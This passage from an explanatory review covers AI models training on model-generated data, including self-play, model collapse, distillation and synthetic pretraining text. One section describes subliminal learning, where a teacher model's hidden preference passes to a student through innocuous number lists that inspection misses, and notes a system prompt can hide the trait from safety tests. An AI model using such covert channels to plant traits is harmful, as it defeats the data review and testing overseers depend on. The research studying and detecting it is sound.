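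Practising on variants may also help without a proof checker. Song, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models*, had a model write five problems similar to the one it had to solve, along with solutions. The model trained briefly on these and then answered the original problem. Average maths scores rose by 5.8 to 7.2 points across six models, even though nothing checked the solutions. But the starting scores look low. The paper reports that Qwen3-8B-Base scored 64.4% on the MATH-500 test before this practice and 74.8% after, while Yu and colleagues at Tencent measured 74.4% for the same model with no extra training. The practice may mostly have helped the model present its answers properly.

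### Starting from random weights

The four proposer–solver systems compared above all began with a model trained on a large part of the internet. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (September 2026) instead starts both the network that writes programs (the generator) and the network that makes predictions (the learner) from random weights.

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that was difficult to predict, much as the other systems reward difficult problems. But a program can always make its output harder to predict by inserting random bytes. They chose a reward based on what the learner had managed to learn so far:

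r = |g · S(θ_now − θ_half)|

Here g is the change that training on the new output would make to the learner's weights, and θ_now − θ_half is how the weights have changed over the second half of training so far. At round 1,000, for example, θ_half is the weights at round 500. S adjusts the scale of each weight's change. The reward is high when the new output would move the weights further in the direction they have been moving. It is low for output the learner has already mastered, which would hardly change the weights, and for random bytes, which would change them in no consistent direction.

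Within 512 rounds, the generator found programs that output the Fibonacci numbers, powers of 3, and quadratic and cubic sequences. A search through 164 million random programs found none of these.

The test was how well the learner could predict natural data that it had never trained on. Guessing evenly among all 256 possible bytes costs 8 bits per byte, and better predictions cost less. With only a million weights, the learners scored as follows:

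| Data | Trained by self-play | Trained on random programs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| C source code | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Small colour photographs | 5.96 | 7.83 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| Human DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The transfer is real, but performance on text is modest. A table of English character frequencies would score between 4.5 and 5 bits. The DNA result also needs careful interpretation because the file writes the four bases in both upper and lower case, often in long runs of the same case. A predictor could get close to 2 bits by using these runs alone, without any information about genetics.

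Larger learners did better, and they improved along a regular curve. For text, ten times as much computation removed about a quarter of the error that more computation could remove. This is at least as fast as published rates for models trained on real text, but self-play levels off at a worse score because it supplies no facts about the world. The learner could also pick up new tasks from examples without changing its weights. It reversed strings almost perfectly and learned to add two numbers after about eight examples.

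Self-play also helped prepare models for ordinary training. A 24-million-weight model that started from self-play needed 320 million tokens of real audio before it stopped improving, compared with 496 million for one that started from random weights. For photographs, it needed 421 million instead of 588 million. By the end of training, the difference in quality had mostly disappeared. These counts exclude the self-play itself, which could take 34 billion tokens, on the grounds that one self-trained model can serve as the starting point for many others.

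## What happens when models train on unchecked copies of their own output

Most of the systems in the last two sections filtered or scored their data before training on it. Much of the text that language models write gets no such check. People post it online, and developers collect web pages to train new models, so some of the old models' output ends up in the new models' training data. Each new model then learns the random quirks in the old models' output, and over enough generations this can cause model collapse.

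### Ten generations of a small language model

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers used OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million weights, and wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They trained generation 0 on the real articles, then gave it each 64-token block of those articles and had it generate the next 64 tokens. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained generation 1 on that dataset, used it to generate the data for generation 2, and continued up to generation 9. They ran the whole sequence five times.

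The researchers tested each generation on real articles and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. OPT-125m started at 115 and reached 34 after training on the real articles. When later generations saw no original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. The models given original data also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the real text may not explain all of the difference.

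The damaged models still predicted Wikipedia much better than OPT-125m had before any of this training, but they wrote poorly. Given a passage about who designed medieval church towers, generation 0 continued with muddled sentences about churches. Generation 5 produced a list of languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to measure how likely it would have been to write the text that later models produced. More and more of that text was highly likely, so variety was shrinking. A growing share was also text that the first model would almost never have written. These were new errors, which later generations learned as if they came from Wikipedia.

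They attribute collapse to three sources of error:

- Statistical error: a finite sample leaves things out by chance. This is the main source, and it would disappear only with unlimited data.
- Expressivity error: the model can't represent the true distribution, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks.
- Approximation error: the training procedure doesn't find the best model, even with unlimited data and a flexible enough network.

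The models generated their data with beam search, which probably sped up the decline. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling in proportion to probability, so unusual wording had little chance of reaching even generation 1. The generated text was also very repetitive, but penalising repetition made the results worse, doubling perplexity compared with the original.

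### Why the spread shrinks

Statistical error alone is enough to cause collapse, and the simplest example needs no neural network. Take n numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². Maximum likelihood picks the Gaussian that makes this sample most probable. Its mean is the sample average, x̄, and its variance is

s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Now draw n new numbers from the fitted Gaussian, fit another one to those, and repeat.

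The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because it measures distances from x̄, which sits at the centre of this particular sample, instead of from μ. For any sample,

(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² = s² + (x̄ − μ)²

The left side averages σ². The last term is the squared error of an average of n numbers, which averages σ²/n. That leaves

E[s²] = (1 − 1/n) σ²

Every round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n, so after t rounds it is (1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ². With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. Most runs keep less than this average, because a few runs that keep much more by chance pull it up. In the median run, only about 13% is left.

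Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at σ² forever. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because the random changes multiply, so a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original value. The fitted mean also drifts, by about σ/√n in the first round, and nothing corrects the drift. In *Position*, a review of the collapse literature, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that this drift, rather than the loss of variety, makes the total error in Shumailov's theorem grow without limit.

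Larger samples slow the process down. If the sample size n starts at 100 and doubles every round, the expected loss of variance is 1% in the first round, then 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which adds up to less than 2% however many rounds follow. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), proves more generally that in Gaussian fitting and linear regression, collapse is almost certain unless the data grows fast enough or the old data stays in use.

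### Why rare cases go first

When the variance falls to 37% of its original value, the standard deviation falls to about 61%. If the mean hasn't changed, the share of samples within one original standard deviation of it rises from 68% to 90%. Values more than three original standard deviations from the mean go from about one in 370 samples to about one in 1.4 million.

Text is more like a long list of separate items, and items disappear from it more abruptly. Suppose a model trains on D statements and then generates D statements at random, each with the same probability as its share of the training set. A statement that makes up a fraction q of the training set is missing from the output with probability (1 − q)ᴰ. If it appeared once, that is about 37% for any large D. If it appeared ten times, the chance is about 1 in 20,000. Once a statement is missing, no later model in the chain can learn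 it.

If this process continues forever, it leaves a single statement repeated D times. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the expected number of rounds before this happens is proportional to D times the entropy (the unpredictability) of the original data. Given about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But individual statements can disappear much sooner. In the same simple model, a statement that appeared once has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round.

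Real language models generalise as well as copy frequencies, so they can write a true sentence that was not in their data. This toy calculation therefore can't predict how quickly they would lose a given fact, but it explains why average scores can look fine while rare content is already disappearing.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

In these examples, each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. Developers don't work that way, since old web pages and books remain available when a new model appears. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether keeping the old data makes a difference. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new dataset of the same size. The new stories replaced the old data in one version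 of the experiment and were added to it in the other.

The table gives the error (cross-entropy loss) on held-out stories:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, adding | Round 4, replacing | Round 10, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, favouring likely words | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

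In the first row, replacement raised perplexity from about 6 to about 18 by round 10. The result in the second row is far worse because the models picked likely words more often when writing the data, which removed rare wording faster. Beam search probably had a similar effect in Shumailov's experiment.

When the researchers kept the old stories and added synthetic ones, the loss fell slightly instead of rising. This doesn't show that the synthetic stories were useful, because the datasets grew each round and the later models therefore trained for more steps. More training would have helped anyway, since on a fifth of the data, training for three passes instead of one lowered the first-round loss from 2.56 to 1.99. But a larger dataset alone doesn't prevent the damage. When the researchers replaced the old stories with a purely synthetic set that grew at the same rate, the loss still rose,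 reaching 2.18 by round 4.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so the "real" data was synthetic too. Continuing to use a fixed original dataset protected the models, regardless of who had written it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns from T real examples. Each later round adds T answers from the latest model, with fresh random noise of variance σ². After n rounds, the expected error is

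σ²d / (T − d − 1)

multiplied by a factor that depends on what happens to the old data:

| Treatment of old data | Factor after n rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with T new examples | n | 100 |
| Replace it with n × T new examples | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 5.2 |
| Keep it and add T new examples | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.63 |

When each round's data replaces the earlier data, every round adds its full noise to the errors already there. If the data accumulates instead, the batch from round i is only 1/i of the total, so its noise has 1/i of the effect and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The 1/i² terms sum to at most π²/6, so the squared error never exceeds about 1.64 times its value after the first round.

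A bounded error can still be a poor result, because if all 100 batches had been real, the error would have fallen to roughly a hundredth of its starting value. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise argues that accumulation can add so much synthetic data that the final model is worse than one trained only on real data.

Accumulation didn't fully protect every kind of model either. When Gerstgrasser's group repeated the test with an image generator trained on celebrity faces, error still rose slowly. The generated faces kept the main differences, such as gender, but glasses and accessories mostly disappeared.

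### Strong model collapse

Developers usually expect more data to make a model better, so a standstill would be costly even if nothing got worse. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that even a little synthetic data can cause one. They studied linear regression on a mixture of real and synthetic examples and found that, with plenty of data, the error is about

σ²d/n + p²c²

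Here n is the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² is the average squared difference between the synthetic answers and the true ones. The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second doesn't. Nothing marks which examples are synthetic, so the model learns an average of the true rule and the wrong one, weighted by their shares of the data. Its answers are off by a fraction p of the difference between the two rules, which gives p²c² when squared and averaged.

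They warn that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause this. The formula supports this, but at 1% the floor is only c²/10,000. If σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 inputs, the ordinary error doesn't fall to the level of the floor until the model has a million examples. With half the data synthetic, the floor is c²/4, and the ordinary error falls to that level after only 400 examples.

The paper also defines synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from the real data's, so human answers that were wrong in a consistent way would produce the same error floor. It holds c² fixed, which means the synthetic answers stay equally wrong however much data there is.

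The evidence from language models is weaker. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of simple stories and another GPT-2 model's imitations of them. Moderate amounts of imitation slowed the improvement from extra data. The researchers expected the curves to flatten eventually, but the experiments did not go far enough to establish that. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the group, described other ways scaling can change, including models "un-learning" skills as synthetic data displaces human data.

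### What counts as collapse

Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Under the strictest, any increase in error compared with training on real data counts as collapse. Others require a catastrophic increase, or error that grows without limit. Some definitions concern a loss of variety, such as the disappearance of rare content, and one concerns output that could never have come from the real data.

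Two research groups define collapse differently, so they disagree about whether it occurred in one experiment with generated faces. Alemohammad and colleagues kept the real photographs and added synthetic ones each round. The error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad's group called this collapse because the images had become worse. Gerstgrasser's group concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, since the error had stopped growing.

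Schaeffer worked on both the accumulation paper and the review, so the review is not a neutral account of this dispute. But its main point is sound and also applies to Shumailov's experiment. In an earlier version of Shumailov's paper, perplexity rose, then fell and settled about 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The later models were clearly worse, but they weren't on their way to becoming useless.

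The more informative questions are what got worse, compared with what, and whether it kept getting worse. On these questions, the theory is fairly consistent. Damage grows without limit when model output replaces the earlier training data, but is limited when the output is added to that data. Even limited damage can cancel most of the benefit of new data.

### Mixing in fresh real data

The web keeps receiving both new human writing and AI text, and nobody can reliably separate the two. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) analyse this situation in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. Their model is a Gaussian, refitted each round to all the data collected so far. Each new batch mixes real data with samples from the latest fit, without labels showing which is which.

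The fitted Gaussian converges to the true one exactly when the following sum is infinite:

Σ (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all the data)

Each term is the fraction of the whole collection that is new and real. With equal batches, the second factor is roughly 1/t in round t. If the real share stays at any fixed level, even 1%, the sum is infinite and the errors eventually disappear. The real share can even fall towards zero, provided it falls slowly enough. A share of 1/ln t meets this condition, but 1/√t falls too fast.

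This result differs from strong model collapse, where any fixed synthetic share leaves a permanent error, because the two make different assumptions about the generator. Dohmatob assumes that the synthetic data never improves, while in Turgeman and Tirer's model it does, because each round's generator has learned from the new real data. For web text, the second assumption is closer to the truth, since developers keep releasing better models, although old AI text stays online.

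"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. As long as less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the total amount of data, just as it would with only real data. Above half, it falls more slowly:

| Synthetic share of each batch | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times as much |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
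| 99% | about 10¹⁵ times |

A tool that could detect AI text would be of little use while such text is in the minority, but very useful once it is the majority. In one simulation where 90% to 95% of the data was synthetic, the full set of a million samples was about a thousand times less informative than the real samples alone.

The theory deals with a Gaussian and considers only statistical error. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on mixtures of real and generated pictures. Every model trained with some fresh real data improved on its starting point, and more real data gave better results. But when the synthetic share was large, the models eventually stopped improving. The theory doesn't predict this, and Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple generator and training method may be the cause.

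### What a checker adds

Developers can filter the synthetic data instead of adding real data, as in training on checked answers. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) worked out in October how this filtering affects linear regression. A model learns from n real examples, then answers m new questions, adding random noise of size τ to each answer. A checker accepts an answer if it lies within δ of the true value, and the model retrains on the accepted answers.

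Without the checker, the error after retraining is roughly

d/n + dτ²/m

The first term is the model's original error. More synthetic answers reduce only the second term, so retraining never makes the model better than it was. With a checker, and with noise larger than both δ and the model's typical error, this becomes roughly

(d/n)(δ/τ)⁴ + dδτ/m

Making the check twice as strict now cuts the first term by a factor of about 16. The noise helps because it sometimes cancels the model's own error, and the checker keeps those answers. If the answers hardly vary, the checker mostly accepts the ones the model already had nearly right, and the model learns little from them. If the check is strict enough, each round shrinks the original error by a constant factor.

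A stricter check isn't always better, because it accepts fewer answers, and if training updates only some of the weights, errors in the others can make the final result worse. The analysis also assumes a checker that never makes mistakes and has access to the true answers, which are the source of the new information. Nobody has such a checker for most of the text on the web.

### Models that learn from each other

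The web contains output from many models. Wu, Zhou and Su's *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (May 2026) represents them as a network in which an arrow from A to B means that B trains on A's output in every round. Sources of real data and models that have stopped learning have no incoming arrows, and both count as stable. In the paper, a model collapses if its error grows without limit relative to the error it would have if all its training data were real.

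One proof shows that collapse depends only on which sources each model learns from. A group of models that learn only from each other will collapse, and so will any model that trains on the group's output, directly or through other models. In one example, three models train on each other, and a fourth trains on real data plus the output of one of the three. The fourth collapses too, even if most of its data is real. However, a model trained entirely on synthetic data is safe if all of its sources are stable or learn only from stable sources.

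The proofs cover linear regression and some other standard statistical methods. They assume that every arrow supplies at least a fixed share of the receiving model's data in each round and that the amount of data doesn't grow quickly. The result describes what happens after unlimited rounds. Probably no major language model belongs to a completely isolated group, since they all train on large amounts of human text. But the fourth model's outcome shows that plenty of real data doesn't always protect a model that keeps receiving data from a bad enough source.

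### Has AI text online ruined newer models?

In the popular account of model collapse, AI text will pollute the web until new models become useless. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article that compares training on AI text to inbreeding. Wu and colleagues say a significant share of web-scraped data is now AI-generated. If the popular account were right, recent models should be getting worse.

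Models have so far improved enormously, contrary to the prediction that they would become useless. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was trained on web pages that contained many answers by OpenAI's models, yet it came close to the best scores of early 2025 on the AIME, a math exam. By late 2026, the leading models had nearly perfect scores on that exam.

AI text may still be harmful. Developers used more computation, better filtering and reinforcement learning over the same years, and any of these could have hidden some damage. Progress on exams with checkable answers is also a poor guide to whether models are losing rare facts or unusual styles of writing. A fair test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on recent web pages and one on the same pages with the AI text removed.

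The worst results come from experiments that replace older data with model output, which isn't what developers do. Meta trained successive Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens, and nobody deleted the older data. Developers also have copies of the web from before AI text was common. People choose which AI text to post and sometimes correct it, which acts as a weak filter that the replacement experiments didn't have. But old copies of the web don't cover recent events, so models have to learn about those from new pages, which mix human and AI text.

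Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare content, though they can't say how much or how fast. They consider this a more realistic danger than a general breakdown, and think it may do the most harm to small groups of people, whose dialects and experiences appear less often in the data.

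## One model producing training data for another

A model can learn from a different model's output, though it learns nothing useful from its own unfiltered output. In what researchers call distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger or better trained.

### What a teacher provides beyond answers

At each point in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token a probability, q. The student gives its own probabilities, p, and trains to reduce

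L = −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ

Suppose a sentence begins "She poured the tea into the", and only three words could come next. Training changes the student's score for each word in proportion to the target minus p, the probability the student gives that word. When the student trains on ordinary text, the target is 1 for the word that appears and 0 for the others. In distillation, the target is q, the probability the teacher gives the word.

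| Next word | Teacher, q | Student, p | Change if the text has "cup" | Change if the student sees q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0 |
| mug | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| pot | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Training on the single word "cup" lowers the student's estimate for "mug", which was already too low. Training on the teacher's probabilities corrects both of the student's errors and doesn't change its estimate for "cup". If the student saw many sentences sampled from the teacher, the changes would average out to those in the last column, so the probabilities mainly let the student learn from much less data. The Hex network in an earlier section benefited from the search's full visit counts for the same reason.

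The student's developers often have only the teacher's text, because companies that sell access to a model rarely reveal all its probabilities. That text can still teach far more than answers alone. An AIME answer carries at most ten bits of information, since there are only 1,000 possibilities, and a right-or-wrong reward in reinforcement learning provides at most one bit per attempt. A worked solution gives the student a target at each of several thousand tokens. Many of those tokens are easy to predict, but the others include the choices that led to the answer.

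### Small models trained on R1's solutions

DeepSeek tested this approach with R1, the successor to R1-Zero. The company collected about 800,000 of its models' answers, three-quarters of them worked solutions to reasoning problems, and trained six smaller open models on them using supervised learning, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. For comparison, DeepSeek applied more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen base model with 32 billion weights.

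| Test | Reinforcement learning | Trained on R1's answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Even a distilled model with 7 billion weights scored 55.5% on AIME, well above the larger model that learned from its own solutions. A small model rarely samples a good long solution, so training has few to reward, while a teacher can supply thousands. This also fits the pass@k results from Yue's group, in which a distilled model scored higher than its base model at every k.

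The comparison leaves out what it took to train R1, the much larger teacher model whose solutions the students copied. None of the students matched R1's 79.8% on AIME, and DeepSeek concluded that going further would still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### When a student can pass its teacher

To outperform its teacher, a student model has to give different answers where the teacher is wrong. Suppose a teacher labels whole numbers as odd or even and makes a random mistake one time in ten. The simplest rule that fits most of the labels is the correct one, so a student that learns this rule will outperform the teacher. If the teacher instead labels every number ending in 0 as odd, it is still wrong one time in ten, but the student can learn the mistake as part of the rule.

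Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested a weak teacher on real tasks in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, using a method that let GPT-4 keep its own answers when it was confident. On language tasks, it usually performed between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. This was clearly better than its teacher, but well below what GPT-4 could do with correct labels. Most of GPT-4's advantage over its teacher came from its own pretraining.

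Filtering can also make the student model better than its teacher on some tests. Microsoft's phi-4, a 2024 model with 14 billion weights, learned largely from data written by GPT-4o. It scored 80.4% on competition maths and 56.1% on GPQA, compared with 74.6% and 50.6% for GPT-4o. Microsoft started from selected human documents, removed doubtful answers by majority vote, and tested code by running it. As a result, phi-4 was trained on a better selection of GPT-4o's work than a typical user would see. It was still much worse than GPT-4o at recalling facts, because a small model has less room to store them and filtering for good reasoning does not add them.

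### Textbooks, rewritten web pages and invented tools

Developers also use model-written text in pretraining. Microsoft popularised this in 2023 with phi-1, a programming model with only 1.3 billion weights. Microsoft trained it on filtered code from the web and less than a billion tokens of textbook-style lessons written by GPT-3.5, and it solved about half the problems on HumanEval, a standard Python test. Microsoft thought that a clear lesson with worked examples teaches more per token than a typical web page. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), the phi-4 developers still found this kind of text useful for reasoning, but acknowledged that it could weaken a model's knowledge of facts and make it more likely to invent them.

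A model can also rewrite existing web pages as clean prose or as questions and answers. The facts then come from the page instead of the model's memory, although the model can still garble them.

Training an AI agent to use tools requires records of multi-step work, such as searching a database, changing a booking and then emailing the customer, but the web has few complete ones. Moonshot AI generated such records for its Kimi K2 model, according to its 2025 technical report. The company collected more than 3,000 real tools and had models generate over 20,000 others, along with tasks and criteria for success. One model played the user, a simulator returned the results of each tool call, and another model judged the agent's attempt. Moonshot kept only the attempts that met the criteria. It also used real programming environments, where tests could check the work, because a simulated tool can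 return results that the real one never would.

### Which synthetic text helps, and how much

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models to compare these kinds of pretraining text under the same conditions. The models had up to 3 billion weights and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. Mistral-7B, an open model, wrote the synthetic text. The researchers measured how well each trained model predicted held-out English text from 15 sources.

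| Synthetic text | Used alone | Mixed with web pages | Best share in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rewrites | No clear advantage over web pages | Better than either alone | About 30% |
| Question-and-answer rewrites | No clear advantage over web pages | Better than either alone | About 50% in small runs, falling towards 30% |
| Textbooks | Clearly worse than web pages | One-third textbooks beats web pages after about 20 billion tokens; two-thirds does not | Under 5% in small runs, rising with scale |

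In large training runs, models trained on one-third rewrites and two-thirds web pages reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web pages alone. However, the comparison used unfiltered web pages. Developers normally filter out most low-quality text first, and rewriting a page also removes some of it, so the speedup over a well-filtered dataset is probably smaller.

Models can do that filtering too. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of web pages selected for educational value. A Llama model graded some of the pages, and those grades were used to train a faster classifier to judge the rest. Training on the selected pages raised scores by 12% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, and by 24% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The Llama model's grades determined which pages later models were trained on, but it wrote none of the text.

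Using a larger model to write training data did not always help. Kang and colleagues had Llama models with 3 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion weights rewrite the same pages. They tested the rewrites by training models with a billion weights on only 5 billion tokens. The 8-billion model's rewrites were better training data than the 3-billion model's, but the 70-billion model's clean rewrites were worse than the 8-billion model's, and its question-and-answer versions were no better. The researchers suggest that the variety of the rewrites or quirks of style may matter more than the size of the model that writes them.

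The results also bear on strong model collapse, the theory that even 1% synthetic data can leave a permanent error. Kang and colleagues fitted curves to their results to estimate each mixture's error with unlimited data and a model of unlimited size. Every mixture of web pages and synthetic text had a lower predicted error than web pages alone. The theory assumes that synthetic data is consistently wrong, but a rewritten page may be closer to the test text than the messy original.

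They describe the poor textbook results as consistent with model collapse. That description seems too strong for the one-third mixture, which overtook pure web text in their experiment. They also tested only one round of training.

Their curves extend to 8 trillion tokens and 400 billion weights, far beyond the actual runs. Synthetic text also seemed to help larger models less, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to the best share of synthetic text for today's leading systems. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) found that the gains from maths problems that a model had built from web documents levelled off at around 300 billion tokens.

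Moonshot ran a smaller comparison for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. Training ten times on the same factual text produced a score of 23.8% on a test of short factual questions, while training once on each of ten rewrites produced 28.9%. The rewrites added no facts, but training on different wordings of a fact apparently helped the model recall it.

### Learning a preference from lists of numbers

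Developers can check synthetic text for errors and offensive content, but a student model trained on it may learn something that no reader would notice in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. In their main experiment, a teacher model that favoured a particular animal wrote lists of numbers. After training on the lists, a student model more often named that animal as its favourite.

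Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They told a model that it loved pandas, for example, then asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They kept only correctly formatted numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the sequences. They trained a control copy on sequences from a model that had no such instruction. Neither copy saw the instruction itself.

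When the teacher's instruction concerned Donald Trump instead of an animal, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B named Trump in about 78% of its answers to a question about its favourite politician, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Other preferences transferred weakly, and students trained on the "elephant", "dog" and "tiger" numbers became less likely to name those animals. In the animal experiments, clean one-word replies fell from 99% to about half of the Qwen students' answers, so the training also disrupted how the model answered.

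The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the panda numbers from the control numbers. Given one sequence of each kind, it would tell which was which about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even that small a difference might be detectable across 10,000 sequences, but it wouldn't show that the numbers had anything to do with pandas.

The teacher and student normally have to share a base model. A short calculation suggests why. Say both start with weights θ, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount a. On any input, the teacher's output changes by about Ja, where J describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student trains to match that output, its weights move in the direction JᵀJa. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

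a · JᵀJa = ‖Ja‖²

which is never negative. Matching the teacher on number lists therefore pulls the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst leaves them no closer, and the same weights also affect how it talks about animals. With a different base model, the same change in output would correspond to different weights, so there is no reason for the trait to follow.

In the panda experiment, the teacher has an instruction instead of altered weights, but this makes less difference than it seems. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that such an instruction acts roughly like a fixed vector added to the network's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. According to the paper, the transfer depends mainly on the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training removes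 most of the effect.

### How fragile the transfer is

The replication found almost no transfer of any trait in Ministral-8B, which is from a third model family. Traits also transferred through continuations of chess openings instead of number lists, though generally less well. The researchers expected one-digit numbers to carry less of the signal than three-digit numbers because there are fewer to choose from, but the effect was stronger with one-digit numbers.

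*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the training method explains much of this unevenness. LoRA saves computing resources by keeping a model's original weights fixed and learning a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. Preferences for cats transferred best at rank 8, while preferences for eagles, owls and wolves needed rank 64. The effect was weaker at very low or very high ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Van der Weijden's group used rank 8 throughout, so some of its failures might have turned out differently at another rank.

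The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation, also matters. This table shows how often students trained with rank-8 LoRA named wolves. The original model named them 8.9% of the time.

| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Answers naming a wolf |
|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | "You are Qwen…" | 20.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are ChatGPT…" | 97.9% |
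| "You are ChatGPT…" | None | 13.0% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 0.9% |

The same student could thus seem obsessed with wolves or seem to avoid them, depending on a single line of text. This makes the channel unreliable, but it also means that a safety test using the wrong system prompt would miss the trait.

Calling the effect an artifact may still be too dismissive. Cloud's group found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI has not explained how that service changes the weights. The calculation above doesn't depend on LoRA, but it shows only the direction of the pull, and the pull may be too weak to matter. The students DeepSeek trained on R1's answers had different base models from R1, so this mechanism probably didn't affect them much. A company that trains a new version of a model on the previous version's output is closer to the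 experiment's conditions.

Reading the training data is a poor defence, but there may be others. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies the trait without that data, from the changes in the student's weights, using directions that correspond to particular words. Someone still has to look for the trait when using such a method.

### What the laboratories disclose

Developers have described many of the ways their models help train later ones. DeepSeek's process was unusually circular. It trained R1 from the base model of its chatbot V3, used V3 to judge some of R1's solutions, and trained V3's chat version on reasoning from an R1-series model. Kang and colleagues note that Meta has added a stage of training on synthetic reasoning data between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

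Models were grading answers for training before they began helping to build whole training environments. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method, published in 2022, a model compared pairs of answers against written principles, and its choices trained the reward model for the next stage. A growing industry now sells simulated workplaces to AI laboratories. Each contains documents, a task and marking criteria. In the forum post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) puts the industry at about $10 billion and describes agents beginning to help build these environments, for instance by interviewing the human experts who design them.

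The amounts of model-made data are much harder to find. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) lists internally generated data among its sources without giving its share. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) measures agents' work in detail and includes building datasets among the tasks of AI research, but it doesn't report what fraction of a new model's training data came from older models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether model-made data is a tenth of current systems' training data or most of it.

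### Does the improvement compound?

If a better model produces better training data, its successor might produce better data still. AI agents can also speed up development by writing code, running experiments and fixing failed training runs, even if all the training data comes from people. The published figures mostly concern this kind of help. A self-play loop that stops improving is weak evidence against faster AI research, because an agent might fix it by building a better verifier.

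Companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI helping with the next model to AI designing it alone, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), Lambert writes that a runaway version would need a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, a larger improvement with each generation, and no loss of efficiency as the process grows.

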